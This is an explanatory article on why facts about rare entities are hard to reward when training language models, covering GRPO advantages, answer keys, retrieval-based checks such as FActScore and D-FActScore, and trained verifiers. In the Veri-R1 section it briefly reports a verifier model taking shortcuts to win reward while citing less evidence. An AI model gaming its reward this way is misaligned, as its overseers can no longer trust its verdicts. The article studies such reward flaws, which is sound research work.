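# Why facts about rare entities are hard to reward when training language models

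## Rare entities and the ways a factual answer is rewarded

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Developers then train it further with rewards. The model answers a question, a procedure scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the score the reward, and the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct the verifier. In arithmetic or programming, a verifier can often check an answer without outside information, by redoing the sum or running the code. But to check a fact about a person, place or book, it needs a written record of that fact, which it must either already have or find.

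That requirement is hard to meet for rare entities, which are named persons, places, organisations or works that few documents mention. The literature also calls them long-tail entities, because a small number of names take up a large share of all text while millions of others appear a handful of times each.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses two questions as examples: where the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, and what the profession is of Tj Singh, who has a credit on the 2012 film *John Carter*. Far more documents give Jordan's birthplace as Brooklyn than record that Singh worked in visual effects. For Singh's profession, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, answered "actor".

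Suppose a policy meets both questions in one training step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the policy answer each question several times and scores every answer against the others in its group. The resulting number is the answer's advantage:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to the same question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is farther from zero.

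Suppose the policy answers the Jordan question four times, with "Brooklyn" three times and "Wilmington", the city where he grew up, once. An accurate verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "Brooklyn" gets an advantage of +0.58 and "Wilmington" gets −1.73. The update makes the policy slightly more likely to answer "Brooklyn", which was already its usual answer.

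For Singh, say the four answers are "visual effects", "actor", "actor" again and "stunt performer". What happens next depends entirely on the verifier:

| Answer | Sound verifier: reward, advantage | Correct answer rejected: reward, advantage | "Actor" rewarded instead: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| visual effects | 1, +1.73 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| actor | 0, −0.58 | 0, 0 | 1, +1 |
| actor | 0, −0.58 | 0, 0 | 1, +1 |
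| stunt performer | 0, −0.58 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. In the table's third column, it leaves all four rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards. The last column combines both errors, and the step trains the policy away from the correct answer. A false negative does less harm on Jordan's question, because a verifier that rejects one phrasing of "Brooklyn" can still reward two other correct answers. Singh's question had only one correct answer among the samples, so the outcome depended on a single verdict.

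### How to tell that an entity is rare

The most direct measure of an entity's rarity is the number of documents in the pretraining corpus that mention it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rises with the count. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted entity mentions for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Indexing the 7.4 trillion tokens took 16 large machines seven days. They then used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States of America, and counted every occurrence of each entity's name and remaining aliases. Most developers keep their corpora private, so outsiders cannot do this for most models.

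Wikipedia page views are the easy substitute, since anyone can request them from Wikipedia's servers. They measure how often people look an entity up, which is not quite the same as how often people write about it, and they exist only for entities that have an article. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh et al., 2026) found 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, but only 40,914 had an English article, so the rarest rivers have no page-view count. The researchers also left out very short articles because they contained too little text to check an answer against, which skews the collection slightly further towards better-known entities.

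Another measure is the number of facts Wikidata records about an entity. Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, property and object, for example a hospital, its location and New York City. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the triples that have the entity as their subject. They put entities with 15 to 100 triples in a "coarse-tail" set and those with fewer than 3 in a "fine-tail" set. They concede that these bounds are arbitrary, because there is no accepted definition of a tail entity. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of the coarse-tail questions and 22.1% of the fine-tail ones, a small difference for such a large drop in recorded facts. One likely reason is that a Wikidata entry reflects the habits of whoever filled it in. Braslavski and colleagues suspect, for instance, that most of those rivers came in bulk from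 an external gazetteer.

Across 2,000 entities, Mozafari and colleagues found an average rank correlation of about 0.76 between corpus mentions and page views, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, the average fell to 0.10, and for persons it was 0.003. This contrast is partly an artefact, because the full sample combines the most and least mentioned entities but omits those in between, which inflates the overall figure. Correlations also tend to shrink within a narrow range, and the average was only 0.41 among the 200 most-mentioned entities. Even so, the correlation for persons is 0.56 among the most-mentioned entities and almost zero among the least-mentioned. Page views can therefore reliably separate Jordan from Singh, but they give little idea whether Singh is rarer in training text than some other member of a film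 crew.

Page views can give different pictures of popularity in different languages. Braslavski and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.16 between English and Chinese page views for natural disasters, against about 0.6 for rivers and for cars, and conclude that popularity measures are "not interchangeable". Cut-off points also vary, even within one paper. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit "long-tail" in their tests to entities with a frequency between 10 and 100, but their pool of long-tail training questions includes anything with a popularity below one million. Entities that rank low within a sample may still be familiar to models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which tests how models label people from short texts, found that even the public figures in the bottom third by page views were highly recognisable to the models.

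A count also doesn't show why an entity is rare. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and sort such knowledge into four overlapping kinds. Linguistic rarity covers languages and dialects with little text, such as Amharic, whose words tokenizers (which split text into units) tend to break into many fragments. Cultural rarity covers events and figures from regions with a small digital presence. For example, models rank American holidays by popularity far better than African ones. Domain-specific rarity includes rare diseases, local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Temporal rarity includes events after the training cut-off and history that few people now write about. These causes need different fixes. A web search may answer a question about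 last month's election in a small town, but it will not help with a parish record that nobody has digitised.

### PopQA, Head-to-Tail and newer measurements

Two datasets supply much of the vocabulary and many of the test questions. Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They sampled Wikidata triples of 16 relationship types, including occupation, place of birth and director, and used hand-written templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions. Each question is labeled with its subject's monthly page views, so popularity is a continuous scale and researchers can choose their own cutoffs. In closed-book tests, where models answer without looking anything up, GPT-Neo 20B scored 16% on the 4,000 least popular questions and 25% overall, while GPT-3 scored 19% and 35%.

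Some of the points in those scores come from guesses rather than knowledge. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models do well on some relationships, such as country, regardless of the entity's popularity, because they can guess the answer from its name. A correct guess would earn the same reward as a remembered fact.

Head-to-Tail divides its entities in advance into head, torso and tail by popularity. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by traffic, such as votes on the film database IMDb, or by the number of facts or authored works where they had no traffic data. They ranked the entities of each type from most to least popular. The entities that account for the first third of total popularity form the head, those that account for the next third form the torso, and the rest form the tail. For IMDb titles, this puts 767 in the head, 4,113 in the torso and more than 7.5 million in the tail.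 The tail therefore includes almost every film, even many with a respectable following.

GPT-4 answered 40.3% of the head questions correctly, 33.4% of the torso questions and 19.0% of the tail questions. The drop was steepest for films, from 59.3% on the head to 10.9% on the tail. Sun and colleagues had invited the models to reply "unsure", and GPT-4 abstained more often on the tail, so its share of wrong answers also fell, from 23.3% on the head to 15.9% on the tail.

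Those results are now dated, and the gap between popular and rare entities has since changed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared the top and bottom fifths by page views. They distinguish facts that a model can complete when given the original passage from those it can also produce in reply to differently worded questions. Gemini-3-Pro completed 99.5% of popular facts and 94.5% of rare ones. Of the facts it could complete, it also gave correct answers to questions on 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut that 21-point gap to 12.5 points. All of these facts come from Wikipedia, so even the bottom fifth includes only entities that have an article.

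Rarity also affects models differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks entities by popularity, measured by their number of Wikidata statements, and reports precision (how much of a model's output is correct) separately from recall (how much of the available knowledge it produces). For DeepSeek V3.2, both rise with popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall rises from 0.34 on the least popular entities to 0.47 on the most popular, while precision falls from 0.69 to 0.62. That pattern would fit a model that attempts less when it knows less, a behaviour that rewards can encourage or eliminate.

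### Where the reward comes from

Training pipelines get factual rewards from four sources, sometimes in combination. The simplest is an answer key, where the verifier compares the policy's answer with a stored one without looking anything up. The key therefore has to contain the correct answer, its variant wordings, and any other equally correct answer. PopQA's rule accepts a response if it contains any of the listed answers word for word. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT for the comparison instead, and its verdicts matched human judgement on 98% of the 840 answers they checked by hand. Because the key supplies the fact, a language model in this role only has to match equivalent answers, for example "VFX artist" and "visual effects".

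Rigid answer keys produce false negatives. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that answers "South Korea" when asked where the pop group Lovelyz formed, while the key has "Seoul". They checked 100 rejected answers from their fine-tail set by hand and classed 45 as simply wrong. The rest included answers at the wrong level of detail, badly generated questions and correct answers in an unexpected form. The key can also be wrong, as when Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles.

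When a fact has several correct answers, the reward designer must also decide how many of them a response has to include. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on rare facts of this sort. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled every verified answer for 45% of them, some but not all for 52%, and none for about 3%. Accepting any one valid answer would reward nearly all of these responses, while requiring the full list would reject more than half.

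A retrieval-based check needs no prepared answer key, so it can score long answers on any subject. In Braslavski and colleagues' version, a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact. A search then ranks paragraphs from a collection of Wikipedia pages, and the language model receives each claim with the top five paragraphs and decides whether any of them supports it. To confirm a claim, the check must find a document about the right entity, that document must contain the fact, and the relevant passage must rank among the top five.

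Each of these conditions can fail. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought localised flooding, and the check marked this claim as unsupported when given only the storm's own article, but as supported when search results were added. The choice of evidence also changes the size of the gap between popular and rare entities. With each river's own article as evidence, 74% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular rivers counted as supported, against 50% for the rarest group. With search results added, the figures were 66% and 53%, so the gap shrank by nearly half even though the answers were the same.

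Search engines also miss some answers, and how often depends on the retriever and on how well known the entity is. Zhang and colleagues tested retrievers on PopQA questions. NV-Embed, which matches passages by meaning, placed an answer among its top ten passages 90% of the time for well-known entities and 55% of the time for long-tail ones. BM25, an older method that matches exact words, did better on long-tail entities (63%) than on well-known ones (54%). A retriever the researchers trained specifically on rare entities reached 75%. These figures overstate how well the check works, since a passage may contain the answer's words without supporting the claim.

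Often the search turns up text that neither supports nor contradicts the claim, which researchers call silent evidence. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, 30.5% of claims were unverifiable and only 1.2% were false. For subjects without one, a web search returned usable evidence in 72% of cases, and even then 41.8% of claims were unverifiable. In training, the verifier must still assign a reward to each unverifiable claim.

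The reward can also come from a model that scores the answer without an answer key or search results. This may be a reward model, trained to predict the scores that people would give, or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. Either must have the fact in its parameters or rely on how plausible the answer looks. "Actor", for example, looks very plausible for someone with a film credit. Badhe and colleagues add that reward models are trained on small datasets that lean heavily towards popular subjects. There is also some evidence that models overestimate their knowledge of people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna responded that they recognised a specific individual for 14 to 20% of names that the researchers had made up. The experiment did not ask the models to judge answers, but a model that makes this mistake may also fail to catch invented facts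 about real people.

A reward can also be computed from corpus counts instead of a judgement of the answer. For example, it might depend on how often "Tj Singh" appears in the same documents as "visual effects", compared with "actor". This requires a searchable index of a very large corpus and names that each refer to only one entity, and the second requirement is harder to meet for rarer entities. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers with an English article. Counts also record only that two terms appear together. The credits of *John Carter* would place Singh's name near "actor" too, and when an entity has only five mentions, one such page can change the result of the comparison.

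Researchers disagree about which part of this process matters most when the entity is rare. Some attribute the problem mainly to the evidence, because the documents and answer keys that any verifier depends on are missing or wrong for such entities. Others attribute it to the judge, which has too little information about the entity to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Still others attribute it to the policy, which has stored or can recall so little about the entity that it seldom produces correct answers for any reward to reinforce.

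## The view that missing or mistaken evidence is the main fault

A verifier that searches for evidence can check an answer about Tj Singh without having learned about him in training. If the search finds a page listing his visual effects credits, the verifier only has to read it and compare it with the policy's answer. On the view that evidence is the main fault, verifiers do this well enough, and rewards fail on rare entities because the relevant page is missing, badly ranked or wrong. Larger corpora and better search engines would then fix the reward without any change to the verifier.

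Research on short questions offers some support for this view. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues both found that models lose far less accuracy on rare entities when they receive retrieved text with the question. The models could evidently use facts they had not memorised when the text supplied them. Long answers are a harder test, because a single biography can contain dozens of facts and the verifier needs evidence for each one.

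### From a long answer to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a way of scoring such answers that later methods have adapted. It follows the steps of the retrieval-based check described earlier: extract atomic claims, search a chosen source (usually Wikipedia) and have a language model judge each claim against the passages found. The score is a simple fraction:

FActScore(*y*) = (claims in *y* that *C* supports) / (all claims in *y*)

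Here *y* is the answer and *C* is the source. Min and colleagues scored individual facts because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score measures whether the source supports each fact, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits lowers it as much as an invented one.

In a 2023 evaluation, three systems each wrote biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. To produce reference scores, freelancers split the biographies into claims and others checked the claims against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which combines a search engine with a language model, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. The scores are now out of date, but the size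 of the drop shows that rarity strongly affected long answers as well as short ones.

PerplexityAI's score also fell by half from the most common people to the rarest, even though it could search the web. This result is less encouraging than those on short questions. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, and copying from the person's page would have earned a nearly perfect score. Either the search failed to find the page or the model misused what it found, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

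The automated version of FActScore estimates a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. This is the error of an average, in which false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. They do not cancel when GRPO uses the score to compare individual answers to the same question, so an automated score could rank two systems correctly and still reward the worse of two biographies.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for evidence with Google Search, so it can in principle check claims about people who have no Wikipedia page. It is less clear how much this adds. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia retriever to save money, and found that its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The paper concluded that the change made very little difference. But two methods can produce similar counts while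 disagreeing about individual claims, and a pooled correlation is weak evidence about obscure subjects, where Google and Wikipedia should differ most.

Song, Kim and Iyyer changed the extraction step in *VeriScore*. They object that FActScore and SAFE assume every claim is verifiable, meaning that someone could plausibly prove it true or false. VeriScore is designed for answers that mix verifiable claims with other material, such as advice or opinion. Human evaluators who compared extracted claims from eight kinds of writing task found VeriScore's more sensible than those of competing methods.

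### Where rarity breaks the process

Reward errors can start when claims are extracted from a response. PerplexityAI wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian writer, is not well documented, which is useful to tell readers about a rare person. FActScore's annotators had a separate label for irrelevant statements, but they marked this one as unsupported. Min and colleagues classed it as irrelevant only when they reviewed the errors. A policy trained on the original label would lose reward for an honest warning. Extracting only verifiable claims should avoid this penalty.

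The simplest failure at the search step is that no page exists. FActScore sampled only people who had an article, so it excluded this case. *LLMpedia* included subjects without one, and for some of them a web search found nothing usable. Changing how results are ranked can't help in those cases, because the corpus lacks the documents.

Sometimes the evidence for a fact is on a page other than the entity's own. PerplexityAI wrote that Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but its page on Arbore doesn't mention it, and the annotator marked the claim as unsupported. So even a paid reader with all of Wikipedia available produced a false negative. A fuller biography would probably have mentioned the newspaper. When an entity's own page contains less, the verifier depends more on finding mentions elsewhere.

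The retriever can also favour passages about a better-known subject, which may partly explain why NV-Embed did so much worse on long-tail entities in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Retrievers of this type turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. A name that was rare in the retriever's training data contributes little to those numbers, so the match depends mostly on the rest of the query. For a claim about the length of one of the smaller Colorado Rivers, the retriever may well return passages about the one that runs through the Grand Canyon.

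The judge then has to interpret what the search returned. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In seven cases, no sentence contradicted the claim, but the annotators rejected it because they expected Wikipedia to mention the fact if it were true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but her page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. That inference is reasonable because both pages are detailed, but it would be a poor one for a minor actor whose three-sentence article omits nearly everything. A later section discusses how a reward should treat such omissions.

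The source itself can also be wrong. One of the 30 claims was that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for best debut director. The claim also appeared in Wikipedia's text, with a citation to a news article that did not support it, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. FActScore's definition, as restated in *OpenFActScore* (2025), assumes that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Here the conflict helped, because the table exposed the mistake. When an entity has only one short page, there is no second passage to compare. Several passages found through a web search add no evidence if they all copy the same page.

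These examples show that each failure can happen but do not show how often. Of the 30 claims, 13 were plain errors that a Wikipedia sentence contradicted. Another 11 involved a page that did not mention the claim, a page that was wrong, or an annotator's mistake. The remaining six were subjective or irrelevant. The sample is small, and Min and colleagues did not break it down by rarity, so evidence problems could be considerably more common among rare entities.

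### Two people called Dick Hanley

A check against a complete and correct source can still go wrong when two people share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has one page for a swimmer with that name, born in 1936, and another for a man from American football, who died on 16 December 1970. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the model Llama-2-13b-chat combined the swimmer's birth date and the other man's death in one paragraph. A reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

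FActScore gives this paragraph 100%. The verifier finds support for the birth date on the swimmer's page and for the date of death on the other page. The process doesn't require both claims to be true of the same man, because the extraction step has already separated them.

Chiang and Lee's corrected metric, D-FActScore, restores this connection. After extracting the claims, it puts those that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual into one group. It then finds the single entity that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that entity's page alone:

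D-FActScore(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) · Σᵢ (claims in group *Aᵢ* that *Cᵢ* supports)

Here |*A*| is the total number of claims in the answer, and *Cᵢ* is the page of the entity matched to group *i*. Suppose a merged biography of Hanley has ten claims, six true only of the swimmer and four true only of his namesake. The claims form one group, which best matches the swimmer, and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.6. If the paragraph openly described two men called Dick Hanley, its claims would form two groups and it would keep its full score.

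The difference can change which biography training favors. Suppose GRPO compares this merged biography with one that is entirely about the swimmer and gets nine out of ten claims right. With FActScore as the reward, they score 1.0 and 0.9, so the merged biography gets an advantage of +1 and the better one gets −1. With D-FActScore, they score 0.6 and 0.9, which reverses the signs.

To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entities on average. Models received the five passages that a search ranked highest for the name and wrote a biography from them. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version of the metric scored the same texts:

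| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

The correction reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu in the human scores. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. These models are old, and newer ones may merge people less often, but a verifier with this flaw would still reward the mistake whenever it occurred.

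A training run would have to use the automatic version, which catches only part of the problem. Grouping the claims lowers Llama's score by 16.4 points with human annotation but only 8.9 with the automatic pipeline. The pipeline's scores for individual biographies correlate at 0.75 with the human ones, which is useful, but many merged biographies could still score too high.

The correction also depends on Wikipedia having already sorted its information into one page per person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a computer science doctoral student who is not in Wikipedia. A search for the student's name finds a LinkedIn profile and several pages on Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. The verifier must first work out which of these belong to the same person, and they may contain too little information to decide. D-FActScore is therefore easiest to apply to people documented well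 enough to have a Wikipedia article.

When the passages covered several people with the same name and the model wrote about just one, it chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views only 45 to 55% of the time, so popularity had little influence on the choice. This suggests that if a verifier ends up with evidence about a more famous namesake, the search ranking is a more likely cause than the way the model reads the results. However, these models were writing biographies, and a model acting as a judge may behave differently.

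### Training the verifier to search

If poor searches are the problem, an obvious remedy is to let the verifier search more than once and train it to do so well. Two recent projects train the verifier itself with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on claims that people have already checked.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each. The model receives a claim, plans how to check it and may search a fixed corpus up to three times. It then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages it relied on. GRPO trains it with this reward:

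*R* = *w* · *R*(label) + *R*(evidence) + *R*(format)

The label term is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The evidence term is the number of passages that both the model cited and the annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them cited or marked. The format term is 1 if the output follows the rules. The weight *w* prevents lucky guesses from earning the full reward. For a claim that is supported or refuted, *w* is 1 if the model cited all of the marked evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise.

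Suppose the annotators marked two sentences as evidence, and the model reaches the right verdict after citing one of them and an irrelevant passage. This is exactly half of the evidence, so *w* is 0 and the correct label adds nothing to the reward. The evidence term is 1/3 and the format term is 1, for a total of 1.33 out of 4. He and colleagues found that without the weight, one of the models began taking shortcuts after about sixty training steps and cited the full evidence less often.

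On FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, the share of claims for which the Qwen model gave both the right label and exactly the right evidence rose from 19% to 49% after training. Under a looser measure, which allows extra passages as long as the model cites all the marked ones, the share rose from 47% to 56%. This suggests that most of the improvement came from citing fewer irrelevant passages, and a smaller part from finding evidence that the untrained model had missed. Accuracy on the label alone rose from 63% to 70%.

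In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved the training to the open web. Their verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, can run searches and open pages, up to 30 actions per claim. It first learned from 4,361 example investigations, in which a larger model proposed the steps and GPT-5.1 reviewed nearly all of them before they ran. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on claims it had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earned 1 point, with small bonuses for valid formatting and for avoiding unnecessary searches. Updates from claims labelled as lacking enough information were given 1.5 times the weight, because the model otherwise learned little from them.

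Across six fact-checking datasets, Qwen3-8B averaged 42% accuracy with no tools and 51% with search. After both stages of training it reached 70%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with its own web search at 65%. Compared with the untrained model using the same tools, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the three datasets that supplied training claims and 14 points on the three that did not. The average number of searches and page visits per claim rose from 2.3 before training to 9.1 afterwards.

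This is the best evidence that a small verifier can learn to investigate, but it is weaker evidence that missing text was the obstacle, because training also changes how the model judges what it finds. During the reinforcement learning stage, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% while the number of searches and page visits fell slightly, from 9.9 to 9.1. The final model repeated itself far less, so its searches may have been more productive, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from this and how much from better judgement.

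Both projects also depend on material that is scarce for rare entities. Veri-R1's reward requires an annotated verdict and annotated evidence. He and colleagues also kept only the claims that GPT-4o could resolve perfectly from the supplied text, about 70% of the total, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. OpenFC discards any page whose publication date it cannot establish, to keep later reports out of the evidence. This makes sense for news claims, but an undated club history or family website may be the only page that mentions a minor local figure. The main results in both papers are averages over all claims and do not show rare entities separately. Neither project used its verifier to reward another model.

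### When the evidence has been found

The main objection to this approach is that verifiers often fail even when given the right text. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. About two thirds came from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, and the rest from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. A model with 9 billion parameters acted as judge.

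The researchers first made the search almost trivial by giving the verifier access only to passages that annotators had selected as evidence, about 50 for each Wikipedia dataset and at most ten for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and for 33 of them the judge had received all the evidence.

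In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge reached no verdict. For example, it did not treat a description of a film as science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In the other 18, the judge gave a definite verdict and the software overruled it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the contradicting sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the result to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for reported speech, blocked a verdict on a claim about Nigerian revenue because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

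No improvement in search could have prevented these errors. But the researchers had set up this condition so that search could hardly fail, and they describe it as a control. They then checked the same claims against the full collections: 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, and 72,768 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset, and the errors on claims with annotated evidence looked quite different:

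| What happened to the evidence | Selected passages | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved, but dropped before judging | 2 | 3 |
| Complete, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the full collections, the annotated evidence was missing or not retrieved in 65 of the 90 errors. This favours the evidence view more than the result with 33 of 34 claims does, but it does not prove that the missing text caused those errors. For AVeriTeC, the researchers could only check whether the search had reached the web pages the annotators cited, and another page may contain the same fact. The verifier was still right about 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims for which the collection lacked at least one cited page.

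Additional searching recovered very little missing evidence. A single search of the full Wikipedia collection failed to find complete evidence for 19 claims. Two procedures that let the model ask follow-up questions completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each dataset. An agent that chose its own searches used about nine model calls per claim but found complete evidence less often than the single search. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54% of the time, compared with 56% for the single search. These procedures used a 9-billion-parameter model without special training, so a verifier trained as in OpenFC might do better.

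Pavlíček and colleagues did not sort their claims by the rarity of the entities, so their study cannot show which kind of error is most common for someone like Singh. His case is more like a search of the full collections, where evidence can be absent or hard to find, than a search of 50 hand-picked passages. The researchers also found an error that could be especially common with rare entities. The correct answer for 65 of the Wikipedia claims was "not enough information". The verifier gave that answer for 49 of them when it searched the selected passages, most of which were unrelated to the subject, but for only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. In nearly all of the remaining cases, it read related text and declared the claim supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether any of those verdicts were justified.

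A search for a little-known person usually returns text about a namesake or a relative, or the cast list of a film the person worked on. A larger corpus will return more of this material. If the judge mistakes it for evidence, the larger corpus could replace some missing rewards with wrong ones.

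## The view that the judge's own missing knowledge is the main fault

Some researchers think the main fault is the judge's own missing knowledge. A judge without a search tool can rely only on what it learned in training, and even a judge that receives the cast list of *John Carter* relies partly on that knowledge to decide whether the list establishes what Tj Singh did. Developers train judges and policies on much the same text, so a fact that few documents record is probably missing from both. The policy answers "actor" because most people with film credits in its training text were actors, and the judge accepts that answer for the same reason.

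A judge that lacks the same facts as the policy does more damage than one that errs at random. Suppose the random judge reverses one verdict in five, whatever the answer. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours the correct ones. The judge that lacks the facts might accept the wrong answer "actor" nine times in ten and the correct but less expected "visual effects" only four times in ten. Training then favours the wrong answer, and asking the judge again only makes that preference more consistent.

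Judges appear to accept many errors of this kind. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, then judge its own answers without an answer key or a search. Its verdicts were right 71% of the time on TriviaQA but only 44% of the time on PopQA, where obscure subjects are more common. Random verdicts would have done better on PopQA, and rejecting every answer would probably have done better still. In *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the same model's accuracy on PopQA at 21%. If that figure also holds here, Qwen3-8B accepted at least 44% of its own wrong answers, and about 70% of them if it accepted all the correct ones. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different prompts and grading methods.

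*CoLoTa* (2025) compares popular and rare entities more directly by pairing questions and claims about well-known entities with counterparts about rare ones. All of them require some commonsense reasoning as well as facts. Accuracy fell more from popular to rare entities when models verified claims than when they answered questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were less accurate on the rare versions but answered them almost as often. Missing facts explain only part of the drop in accuracy, since models also made more reasoning errors about rare entities.

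### How a judge scores what it does not know

A judge that knows nothing about a claim could just as easily reject it as accept it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that its training examples determine which it does. Their hypothesis covers any finetuning, meaning further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. When an example is familiar, the model can link the question to the correct response. When it is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by learning what the responses to unfamiliar examples tend to be. The best it can do is a single distribution of responses for all of them, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess":

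blind guess = arg min over *P* of Σᵢ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, *sᵢ* is the target response or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. The distribution *P* does not depend on the question. Under the hypothesis, a finetuned model falls back on *P* whenever a new question is unfamiliar to it.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. In one test, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly from A to D, while the target answers to unfamiliar ones were only B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. In another test, the researchers labelled unfamiliar TriviaQA questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. This pattern disappeared when they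 assigned the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity.

Reinforcement learning produced similar behaviour. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the policy guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3, but abstained when that reward was 0.

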